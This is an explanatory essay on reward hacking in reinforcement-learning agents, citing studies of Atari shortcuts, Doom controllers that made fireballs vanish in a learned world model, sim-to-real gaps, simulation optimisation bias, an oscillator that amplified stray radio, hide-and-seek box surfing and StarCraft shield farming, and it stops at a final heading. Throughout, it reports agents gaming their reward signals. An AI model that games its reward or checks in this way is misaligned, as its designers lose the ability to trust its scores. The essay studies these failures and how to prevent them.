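Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents playing Pong rely on the opponent's paddle. They discovered this with SCoBots, agents that extract the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as the distance between two paddles, and then choose an action. The reliance was visible because a person can read each of these steps.

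Conventional pixel-based agents were then tested on Pong with an invisible opponent that played as before. They failed to catch the ball, even though it was still visible. The usual tool for inspecting such networks, a map of the parts of the image that influence a decision, had not revealed the problem. It highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, but it doesn't show how the network uses them.

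In another version, the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Five of the six pixel-based agents that Blüml and colleagues tested went from winning to losing by 13 to 18 points. The sixth, IMPALA, still won, by 6 points instead of 9, so learning from pixels doesn't inevitably produce the shortcut. A PPO agent that saw only the outlines of the objects also kept winning, by 12 points instead of 19.

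With a score of −15, the frozen PPO agent still returned some balls and did better than random play. Human players averaged the same score on the original game.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the modified games, included a control for whether the variant is simply harder for an agent. A PPO agent trained on the original game won it by 16.0 points, but lost by 12.6 when run frozen against the motionless opponent. A PPO agent trained against that opponent from the start won by 18.1, so the variant was still winnable, but the frozen policy had not learned to win it.

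An agent that follows the opponent's paddle still earns its points by playing Pong as its designers intended, so this isn't quite an exploit in the sense used here. But like many exploits, the behaviour depends on a quirk of the environment and stops working when the quirk disappears. The evidence for it is strongest in SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. Delfosse and colleagues corrected the behaviour by preventing a SCoBot from comparing the heights of the two paddles. For pixel-based agents, moving the opponent far from the ball also makes the image unfamiliar, which might confuse the network in other ways. A more direct test would place the opponent's paddle at various heights and check whether the agent's paddle goes to the same height.

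### Kangaroo without the monkeys

Kangaroo looks like a better test of an exploit. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top of the screen to rescue her joey. She gets points for reaching the joey, but also for collecting fruit and punching the monkeys that attack her. According to Blüml and colleagues, trained agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. This resembles the boat that circled for points and never finished its race.

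The habit produces high scores on the original game, where the six pixel-based agents averaged between 6,244 and 14,269 points, compared with 3,035 for expert human players in earlier research. Blüml and colleagues then ran the agents, without further training, on a version without monkeys or falling coconuts, where nothing stops the kangaroo from walking to her joey. Three of the agents averaged between 15 and 81 points, one averaged 6, and PPO and IMPALA scored zero. The online players' average rose from 460 on the original to 2,431.

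The test removed the monkeys, which were the source of the points. The exploit failed to transfer in the sense that the agents could no longer score from it, but the boat's exploit would fail in the same way if somebody removed the targets from its lagoon. We can't tell from this test whether the agents would have gone on punching monkeys in a new setting that still had some.

The agents scored zero, so they didn't switch to the rescue when punching stopped earning points. One reason may be that they had never learned that the rescue earns points. In the 2024 *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained a PPO agent directly on the version without enemies, and it also scored 0. They explain that their agents had never observed a reward for reaching the end of the level. That training lasted only 10 million frames, and an agent trained for longer might have found the joey.

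The published results for this version include only the frozen agents' scores, with no description of what the agents did. An agent that kept its old habit and stood on the bottom floor punching the air would get 0, but so would one that lost the habit and jittered in a corner because its network could no longer process the screen correctly. A video of a few games might be enough to tell which happened.

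HackAtari includes versions that would make a better test. One removes only the coconuts, another starts the kangaroo on a random floor, and both keep the monkeys. If a frozen agent kept punching monkeys for points after starting on an unfamiliar floor, the habit would have transferred to a new starting state. Neither version is among the 32 that Blüml and colleagues scored.

Delfosse and colleagues used extra rewards to guide SCoBots towards the joey, and the guided agents completed the level in every evaluation. These agents could also serve as control agents, since they lack the punching habit.

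### Is the flaw gone, or has the policy broken down?

Retraining can partly distinguish between these explanations. The table shows PPO results from the 2024 *HackAtari* paper, where Delfosse and colleagues trained all agents for 10 million frames.

| Game and change | Original game | Frozen on the variant | Retrained on the variant | Random play on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
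| Boxing: the player has only one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the variant still offered plenty of points that PPO could learn to get, so the frozen policy's low scores were due to the policy rather than the game. But the retrained agent may have found a new source of points, like the buoy in the invented race, so its score doesn't show that an old exploit would still work.

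The last two rows don't show whether the changes disrupted the frozen policies. Points were available in both variants, since people scored far more without the barrels or the monkeys than with them. But PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the variants, so a frozen PPO agent could score 0 whether or not the change disrupted its policy.

A change of colour gives a clearer answer because the rules stay the same. Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent, which learned from the screen, nevertheless fell from 99 to −1 in Boxing when its own boxer turned red. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, a change of colour cut its score from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 that random play scores on the same version. The PPO agent that saw only outlines scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the change and lost about 1% of its score in River Raid, so both games were still as playable as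 before. An exploit learned from pixels would probably have failed along with the agent's ordinary play.

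## Do exploits of a simulator work outside it?

In the clearest measured case, exploits of a simulator did not work outside it. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained controllers inside a neural network's imitation of the computer game Doom, then ran them in the game itself without further training. Controllers that survived almost to the time limit in the imitation lasted about six seconds on average in the game. This result is easier to interpret than most of the Atari tests because the imitation was meant to be a copy of the game.

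The task, Take Cover, comes from VizDoom, a version of Doom for research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). An agent solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of Doom played with random actions and used them to train a world model, a neural network that imitates an environment and then takes its place. One part of the model compresses each frame into a list of 64 numbers. A second part keeps a memory of the game so far and uses it, along with the current list and the player's action, to predict the next list and whether the player is about to die. These predictions are enough to run a whole game without Doom, so Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a controller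 on Doom itself.

The controller, a much smaller network with 1,088 parameters, then learned to survive in the generated game. Like the Q\*bert agents, it learned through an evolution strategy. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a second version of the paper, adds that each candidate's score was its average over 16 games, so a single lucky start counted for less than in the Q\*bert runs.

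In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement can do in Doom. The world model had learned only from random play, and the controller had found situations in which the model's predictions were wrong.

The controller also had an unusual advantage because it received the world model's memory as an input. In the generated game, that memory determines what happens next, so the controller could learn which movements led to a future without fireballs. In the actual game, the world model still runs alongside and supplies its memory, but Doom's own program controls the fireballs, so moving the memory into a "no fireballs" state has no effect on them.

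### The same controllers in the imitation and the game

The world model gives a probability distribution for the next frame, made of several overlapping bell curves, and the program draws the frame from it. One curve might represent a monster holding its fire and another a fireball forming. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the most likely outcome, so the generated game is almost deterministic. At a high temperature, fireballs take less predictable paths, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason.

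Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 actual games. The table gives average survival in time steps, with standard deviations.

| Temperature during training | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
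| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The first row has the most dramatic result, but it reflects a faulty world model more than a skilled exploit. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the model can't switch from the curve in which they hold their fire to the one in which they shoot. The controller therefore had no chance to learn to dodge, and one that stood still would also have scored close to 2,100.

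The second row looks much the same, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't say whether the monsters fired at 0.50, or which row, if any, contains the controller that made fireballs vanish. They describe the exploit well and measure frozen controllers well, but give no score for that trick in the actual game. We can infer from how Doom works that it fails there.

The later rows provide a control that most of the Atari tests lacked. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 used the same kind of world model and the same compressed images, and it survived for 1,092 steps in the actual game. A general inability to read the real game's screen therefore doesn't explain the low scores in the first two rows. The control isn't perfect, because training at a high temperature also teaches a controller to cope with surprises, which could help it with any unfamiliar image.

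The controllers trained at 1.15 and 1.30 did slightly better in the actual game than in the imitation. They may still have exploited the model's errors, because the extra randomness made the imitation harder than Doom, and a controller could lose whatever it had gained from those errors and still do better in Doom. Too much randomness also hurt performance. The average in the actual game fell from 1,092 at 1.15 to 753 at 1.30, although survival times became more consistent.

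Another remedy is to correct the world model. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest running the trained controller in the actual game, adding what happens to the recordings, and training the world model again. The new recordings would show fireballs that keep coming despite the odd movements that had seemed to extinguish them. One round of training was enough for Take Cover.

### Simulated robots and physical ones

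The hand-written rules of most robot simulators also contain errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), traces the reality gap between simulators and physical machines to three sources: physical effects the simulator leaves out, wrong values for quantities such as mass, and the calculation of continuous motion in small time steps. Even two simulators of rigid objects can produce noticeably different results, often because they handle friction and contact differently.

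The review describes a 2019 comparison by Collins and colleagues, who recorded a real robot with motion capture and compared its movements with the predictions of five simulators. The simulators predicted the robot's own motion accurately but did worse when it pushed or struck objects. An agent that searches for the highest simulated score may therefore find more simulation errors in collisions than in slow arm movements.

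In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) hypothesized that when robot controllers are evolved in simulation, those with the best simulated scores often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly, so a high score in simulation conflicts with success on the real robot. If they are right, a longer search in the same simulator can produce a controller that performs worse on the robot.

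Their remedy was to search for controllers with both a high simulated score and a small expected disagreement between simulation and reality. The program tests some controllers on the physical robot and uses the results to estimate the disagreement for the rest. In earlier work, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) applied the method to a four-legged robot with eight joints and found efficient walking controllers that transferred well. That result fits the hypothesis, but the method could also succeed if the controllers it avoided were merely fragile and did not exploit the simulator.

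The difference between fragile and exploitative controllers matters because solutions found in simulation often don't work well on the physical device (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013, *Crossing the Reality Gap*). For example, Muratore and colleagues point out in their review that a simulator that underestimates friction can produce motor commands too weak to get the robot moving. The robot may still have learned a sensible gait, and we wouldn't normally call its policy's reliance on a wrong friction value an exploit.

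Some tricks found in simulation don't obviously depend on false physics. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues, looking for varied ways of walking, removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. It took advantage of the missing rule, and a physical robot with strong enough hips might be able to do something similar, depending on the floor, the friction and the motors. This humanoid, however, existed only in the simulator.

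### Two balancing machines

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained policies on two laboratory machines without further training. One machine tilts a plate to bring a ball to rest at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers trained a PPO policy for each machine in a simulator fixed at the manufacturer's values, and the policies solved the tasks in simulation.

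On the physical ball balancer, the policy was tested five times from each of eight starting positions and failed in 38 of the 40 trials. On the physical cart, the policy failed in all 10 trials. The researchers had added noise to the simulated sensors during training, but that alone didn't prepare the policies for the real machines.

Muratore and colleagues suspected that friction explained the failures on the ball balancer. When they changed one quantity at a time in simulation, policies trained on fixed values coped worse with changes in friction, the ball's mass and delays to the motor commands than policies trained on varied values. They didn't test friction separately on the physical balancer. On the cart, they suspected a worn plastic gear that the simulator didn't model.

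These results measure the reality gap well but are weaker evidence about exploits. The PPO policy may have relied on physics that exists only in the simulator, or it may have used a sensible balancing method that was tuned too finely to the simulator. Its score on the physical machine would be the same in both cases. Recording the policy's movements and checking which simulated effects they need could distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers reported only scores.

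Comparing policies' scores in simulation and on a real robot gives a rough warning of simulator exploits without anyone inspecting the movements. According to the review, Kadian and colleagues (2020) ran robot navigation policies in both settings and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that policies that score higher in simulation also tend to score higher in reality, while a low correlation suggests that agents have been exploiting the simulator.

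The same calculation on the five average scores in the Doom table gives a correlation of −0.91, meaning that controllers that scored higher in their imitation of the game tended to score lower in the game itself. This is only an illustration, because the correlation is meant for policies tested in one simulator, and here each temperature also made the imitation easier or harder.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

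The best score from a simulator tends to be too high, even when the simulator's errors point in no particular direction, because picking the highest score favours errors that raised it. Muratore and colleagues call this simulation optimisation bias. Similarly, the student with the highest mark on one short exam is probably good, but was probably also lucky in the questions, and will tend to do a little worse next time.

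Suppose a designer can vary the masses, friction and delays in a simulator. Let ξ stand for one complete choice of these values, and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return of policy θ in the resulting simulator. The policy's true average, J(θ), is its expected return over all the simulators the designer might draw. Training can't use all of them, so the algorithm draws n simulators and works with the average over those:

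Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + J(θ, ξ₂) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

This estimate is unbiased for a policy chosen before the simulators are drawn. It may be too high or too low in any one draw, but its average over all possible draws is J(θ). Choosing the policy after the draw biases the estimate, because the algorithm then favours policies that suit those particular simulators.

Let θ\* be the policy with the highest true average. Whatever simulators come up, the policy that wins in training scores at least as much on them as θ\* does. If it didn't, θ\* would have won. Averaging over all possible draws gives

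E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ\*)] = J(θ\*) = max J(θ)

The left side is the expected best score in training, and the right side is the best true average any policy could achieve. The difference between them is the simulation optimisation bias. It can't be negative, so the winning score in training is too optimistic on average. The winning policy's true average can't exceed the right side, so its score is expected to drop on new simulators by at least the bias.

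Drawing more simulators can't increase the bias. Suppose we draw six, leave out each one in turn to get six sets of five, and find the best policy for each set. A single policy for all six simulators can't score higher than the average of these six best scores, because on each set it can at most match that set's best policy. The expected best training score with six simulators is therefore no higher than with five.

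### Ten simulators with ten flaws

An invented example shows how the bias can select an exploit. A simulator has exactly one of ten possible flaws, each equally likely. Playing as intended always scores 10. For each flaw, there is one glitch policy that scores 20 in a simulator with that flaw and 0 in any other.

Over all simulators, a glitch policy averages

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2

so honest play, with an average of 10, is much better. But an algorithm that trains on a single simulator never finds this out. That simulator has some flaw, the matching glitch pays 20, and the glitch wins every time. The simulation optimisation bias is 20 − 10 = 10, and the winner's expected score drops by 18, from 20 in training to 2 on a new simulator.

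Now suppose the algorithm draws five simulators independently and averages the scores. A glitch whose flaw appears in k of them scores 20k/5, or 4k. With two appearances it scores 8 and loses to honest play, but with three it scores 12 and wins. The chance that a given flaw appears at least three times in five draws is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

There are ten flaws, and no two of them can both appear at least three times in five draws, so we can add their chances to get a total of about 8.6%. The table gives the results for several numbers of simulators. Odd numbers avoid ties between honest play and a glitch.

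| Simulators in training | Appearances a glitch needs to win | Chance that a glitch wins | Expected best score in training | Expected score on a new simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 28% | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.6% | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.9% | 10.01 | 9.9 |

Training across several simulators discourages exploits even if no one finds or repairs the flaws. A glitch would still earn a reward of 20 in the simulators that have it, but most of the training simulators don't, so using it everywhere is no longer worthwhile. The algorithm learns to play as intended because that earns some reward in every simulator.

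The example assumes that each policy does the same thing everywhere. A policy with a memory could test for the flaws at the start of an episode and use whichever exploit worked. It would keep its high score across all ten kinds of simulator, but on a physical machine with none of the flaws, it might keep testing for them and never attempt the intended task. This is a possibility rather than a finding, but it means that randomising a simulator doesn't necessarily stop exploits from scoring well if the agent can tell which kind of simulator it is in.

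### Randomising simulators in practice

Domain randomisation is the deliberate variation of a simulator's settings. The review by Muratore and colleagues lists masses, shapes, friction, motor delays, sensor noise and camera positions among the settings researchers commonly vary. The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added noise to simulated sensors and motors in what was arguably the first successful transfer of a learned robot controller from simulation to reality.

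In the experiments with the two balancing machines, policies trained on varied simulators transferred to the physical machines in most cases, while those trained on fixed values almost always failed. Muratore and colleagues also used the theory above to decide when to stop training. Their program works roughly as follows:

1. It trains a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. It draws new sets of simulators and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
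3. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on that reference policy's simulators.
4. If the reference policies do much better there, the candidate was too specialised, and the program starts again with more simulators.

The comparison takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve the same task many times. It also doesn't show why a candidate is too specialised, since the reference policies would look better whether the candidate relied on a glitch or on a balancing method tuned too closely to one value of friction.

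In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison entirely in simulation. They used four standard MuJoCo tasks and multiplied two physical quantities in each, such as mass, friction or gravity, by factors between 0.1 and 3. One PPO policy trained only on the default values, and another trained on 26 versions of the task. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them on 100 versions that neither had trained on.

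They also tried a third method, in which PPO trained only on the default values but a second algorithm adjusted its reward. That algorithm received only the policy's total score on 25 other versions, and it kept adjustments that raised this score. The table gives average returns on the 100 new versions over five training runs.

| Task | Trained on default values | Trained on 26 versions | Default values with adjusted reward |
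|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Randomised training raised the average on every task and roughly doubled it on two. Results for the half-cheetah varied widely between runs, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. Policies trained with the adjusted reward did about as well overall, even though they trained in a single version of the physics. This suggests that selecting policies by their score outside the training environment can help without varying that environment. Usaratniwart and colleagues caution that some of the benefit may come from picking the best of many trained policies, not from the adjusted reward.

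The 100 test versions were new, but they came from the same range as the 26 training versions. When the researchers set both physical quantities outside that range, up to 4.5 times their default values, the policies with adjusted rewards lost much of their performance. They still did well on most tasks when only one quantity was out of range. A physical robot may differ from its simulator in many quantities at once, and also in effects that the simulator has no setting for.

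### Flaws that randomising leaves in place

Suppose we add an eleventh flaw to the invented example, and every simulator has it. Exploiting it scores 20 in all of them, so it beats honest play however many simulators are used for training. The simulation optimisation bias is now zero, because exploiting the flaw is the best policy across the simulators and its training score accurately predicts its score on the next one. It scores 0 only on the physical machine, so no amount of testing in the simulators would reveal the failure.

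This can happen whenever the flaw is in a part of the program that the designer doesn't vary. Changing friction and mass, for example, wouldn't remove the rule that let the hide-and-seek agents push themselves along in mid-air. Someone has to notice such a rule and change it, or test the policy somewhere else.

Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the target lies within the range of simulators used for training, which nobody can guarantee for a physical machine. In their experiments, the ball balancer was evidently close enough to that range, but all policies lost more performance on the cart with the worn gear.

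Theoretical guarantees depend on a similar condition. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) compares a policy that is optimal across a class of simulators with the best possible policy for the real environment. If the class is finite, or varies smoothly enough, the first policy's total loss grows more slowly than the length of the episode, so its average loss per step becomes small in long episodes. In the eleven-flaw example, using the glitch earns 10 less than honest play in every real episode, and would keep falling behind in a longer one. A guarantee of this kind therefore can't cover a class of simulators that all share a flaw the real environment lacks.

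Raising the temperature in the Doom experiment had similar strengths and limits. It varied what the world model did next, so a trick that depended on one exact prediction became less reliable. But it couldn't add anything the model had never learned. If the model had contained no fireballs, more random sampling would not have taught the controller to dodge them.

### A circuit that used its laboratory

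Learning on physical hardware avoids simulator bugs, but the result can still depend on where the learning took place. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The algorithm set switches on a board to connect transistors in different ways, and each candidate was a real circuit. The researchers deliberately left out capacitors, which oscillators normally use to keep time.

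A circuit scored well if it produced a steady signal close to 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The metal tracks on the board were acting as an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

The exploit depended on both a weakness in the scoring and a particular laboratory. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals were steady for that long. A longer test might have rejected the circuit. The circuit might also have failed in a different room, because the tracks on the board were picking up a signal from the laboratory's computers.

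The circuit evolved under real physics, so there was no reality gap, but it was probably as environment-bound as a policy that relies on a simulator bug. To test this directly, one could leave every switch as it was, turn off the nearby computers and measure the output again. Rerunning the evolutionary algorithm in a room with fewer stray signals wouldn't test the same circuit, since the algorithm might find a new one that relies on another signal.

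## Why did the learned exploits stay local while new ones kept appearing?

The exploits probably stayed local because training reinforced what an agent did in the states it reached and left its behaviour elsewhere to chance. New exploits kept appearing because researchers kept running the same learning algorithms, which search for anything that earns reward. On this account, a trained policy contains an exploit that the algorithm found but not the ability to search for more. The explanation for why exploits stayed local follows largely from the mathematics of training. The claim that the algorithm rather than the policy did the searching is an inference from case histories, most of them reported by researchers who were studying something else.

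### What one training update changes

Many of the agents described above learned through PPO, which belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, write out the basic formula behind the family. With a step size α added, one update is

θ_new = θ + α E[Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters θ to make that action more likely. The advantage Âₜ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative.

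E averages over states and actions from games the current policy has just played. States the policy never reaches add nothing to this average, however many games it plays. PPO also limits how much one round of training can change the policy by comparing the new and old probabilities of each action, but it makes this comparison only for actions in the recorded games.

If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, training would leave the entries for unvisited states at their starting values. A neural network uses the same parameters everywhere, so an update based on state s also changes what the agent does in an unvisited state s′. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of an action a′ there is approximately

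α Â ∇ log π(a′ | s′) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The dot product measures how much the network's responses in the two states depend on the same parameters in the same way. It can be positive, negative or zero, and the training reward does not ensure that it has the right value for s′.

A tiny policy for the invented boat race shows the effect. It steers left or right based on two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if there is a target on the left and 0 if not. The second, x₂, is 1 for blue water and −1 for green. The probability of steering left is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both parameters start at zero. In training, the boat is always in blue water with a target on its left, and steering left earns a reward. If the step size and advantage are both 1, the first update raises both parameters to 0.5. Later updates also raise them equally, because both inputs are always 1.

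| Situation | Chance of steering left at the start | After one update | When both parameters reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target on the left, blue water (training) | 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Target on the left, green water | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No target, blue water | 50% | 62% | 99% |

The policy plays the training track almost perfectly, but it would steer at random on green water and turn left on blue water even when there is no target to hit. Longer training on the same track can't fix this, because the target and the blue water always appear together. Real networks have far more parameters and random starting values, so their behaviour on green water is harder to predict. The PPO agent that lost its skill at Boxing when its boxer turned red may have had a similar problem.

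The evolution strategies behind the Q\*bert and Doom agents also can't distinguish between two networks that behave differently only in states their games never reach, because both networks get the same score.

### Why training gave no reason to look for loopholes

On a single track, a policy that always circles the lagoon can earn the same reward as one that searches for loopholes. Suppose the searching policy tries various places in turn and stays wherever a lap earns reward. If it tries the lagoon first, both policies take the same actions in every training game and earn 30, so the training data are identical for both. If it tries the lagoon second, it wastes a lap and earns 27, so training pushes it towards going straight to the lagoon.

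A small network trained from scratch also has no concept of a loophole. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that such agents have "no prior understanding of how a game is intended to be played". A loophole is a gap between what scores and what the designer wanted, but the agent's inputs don't include what the designer wanted. The network receives the same kind of number whether a point comes from a glitch or from good play, so it has no reason to group glitches together or to expect more of them elsewhere. Language models, by contrast, have read about loopholes and can do some of the searching for them.

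### Training agents to find bugs

Some game developers use this search deliberately. Bergdahl and colleagues at the game publisher Electronic Arts built a test level in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops a player from walking through. They rewarded PPO agents for moving towards a series of goals and penalised them for moving away. The PPO agents learned to take the shortcut through the wall, while a conventional scripted agent, which followed a premade map of walkable routes, never did.

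The researchers also mapped where the agents went during training. Early on, the agents spread evenly across the level, which is how they found the bug. By the end, they had largely stopped exploring and followed a nearly optimal path to the goals, through the faulty wall.

A second level contained five spots where a player would get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues found all five by plotting where the agents were when training episodes ended. The training record was useful here because a finished agent that had learned to avoid the traps would probably have revealed fewer of them.

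Bergdahl and colleagues recommend retraining or fine-tuning the agents whenever the game changes, and present this as an advantage over scripts, which someone has to rewrite. We would expect retraining to be necessary if the search for exploits happens during training. They didn't test whether a trained agent would walk through a different faulty wall without further training, though it might. The agents sensed their surroundings partly through 12 rays. If the rays stopped only at collision surfaces, as is common in game engines, a faulty wall would look like an open doorway, and an agent could walk through many such walls without any concept of a bug.

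### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment has the longest history of successive exploits. Two teams of one to three agents played in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

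In the early arena, which had no edges, some hiders learned to run away endlessly. They ran backwards, holding up a piece of wall as a shield, and Dharna and colleagues recount that this always won. According to Packt Hub's summary of the project, hiders learned to run away only "in rare cases". Both accounts can be true if the trick was hard to find but unbeatable once found. Once the arena had walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, running away was no longer worthwhile, and further training produced other strategies.

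The table's figures come from Baker and colleagues, except for the number of games before the last stage, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
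| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Surfing relied on the mid-air pushing described earlier, because a box moved with the agent holding it. This flaw was in the simulator from the first game. Even after the hiders began locking the ramps, which gave the seekers a strong reason to find another way in, surfing took about 270 million more games to appear. A seeker that could look for loopholes during play would have had 144 steps per game to experiment, and we might expect it to have found surfing much sooner.

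Two other exploits fall outside the six stages that Baker and colleagues describe. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which made the ramps pass through the wall. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Each exploit relied on a particular error in how the simulator handled contact, so fixing one error wouldn't necessarily fix the other.

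However, surfing wasn't confined to one arrangement of the arena. The walls, boxes and starting positions varied from game to game, and this variety helped the agents discover new strategies. All three training set-ups with random walls reached all six stages, while the four without walls reached only two or four. Varying the layouts would reduce the simulation optimisation bias described earlier, but it couldn't discourage surfing, because in every layout agents could push without touching the ground. The exploit depended on that rule of the simulator, and if pushing required contact with the ground, a seeker on top of a box presumably couldn't move it.

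### Did the agents' skills carry over?

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything in hide-and-seek that they could use elsewhere. They made five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls, replaced the last layer of the network, and continued training on each task. For comparison, they trained other agents from scratch or started them from a policy rewarded for exploring. Because the hide-and-seek agents could keep learning on the new tasks, this test is easier to pass than one that freezes the policy.

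The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three of the five tasks, but the differences were small. On a task that asked for a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, although they had built shelters in millions of games. Policies saved from the first stage, before the agents used any tools, did about as well on the building tasks as policies from later stages. OpenAI concluded in its post on the project that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but couldn't use this skill in other contexts with only a little further training.

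Baker and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the successful cases reused the network's way of representing objects, and that the skills themselves were too entangled with hide-and-seek to reuse. The results concern ordinary skills, but they fit the explanation above of why exploits stay local, since nothing in hide-and-seek rewarded the agents for keeping their building skills separate from the game. Box surfing came from the same training, so it was probably not much easier to separate.

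### StarCraft agents under two kinds of reward

The StarCraft agents found different exploits under different rewards. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in program controls the other. By default, agents earn rewards for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. A simpler option rewards only the outcome, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

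Under the default reward, agents could earn more by letting an enemy's shields recover, because the reward counted shield damage but not regrowth. Suppose each point of damage earns 1 and an enemy has 50 shield points. The agents earn 50 for removing the shield, and if they hold their fire until it regrows, they can earn another 50. Subtracting 1 for each shield point regained would make the total reward for the cycle zero, for the same reason that safe shaping rewards cancel out when an agent returns to the state where it started.

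In experiments without shaped rewards, the agents learned the other exploit, leaving the control area so that the game's own program took over the fighting. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well until the team looked at what the agents were doing.

A rough calculation shows why this would increase the reward. An agent early in training that loses every battle gets −1 each time. If the armies are equal and the same program commands both, each side should win about half the battles, for an average reward near 0. Leaving the area is also much easier to learn than coordinating an attack. In the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues further limited the built-in program's help by stopping idle friendly units from automatically fighting back when attacked.

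The order of the two exploits is uncertain. Dharna and colleagues put shield farming first. Foerster, in the same paper, says the escape from the control area happened in "the first experiments" without shaped rewards. He may mean the first experiments without shaped rewards, which could have come after the shield fix, or the first experiments overall.

The argument for a new search holds regardless of the order. Shield farming earns nothing under the simpler reward, which counts only wins and losses. Leaving the control area relied on a different flaw, in the software that connected the agents to the game. Most likely, the researchers trained the agents separately under each reward, and the algorithm found whatever scored well under that reward.

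### Robots that moved without their feet

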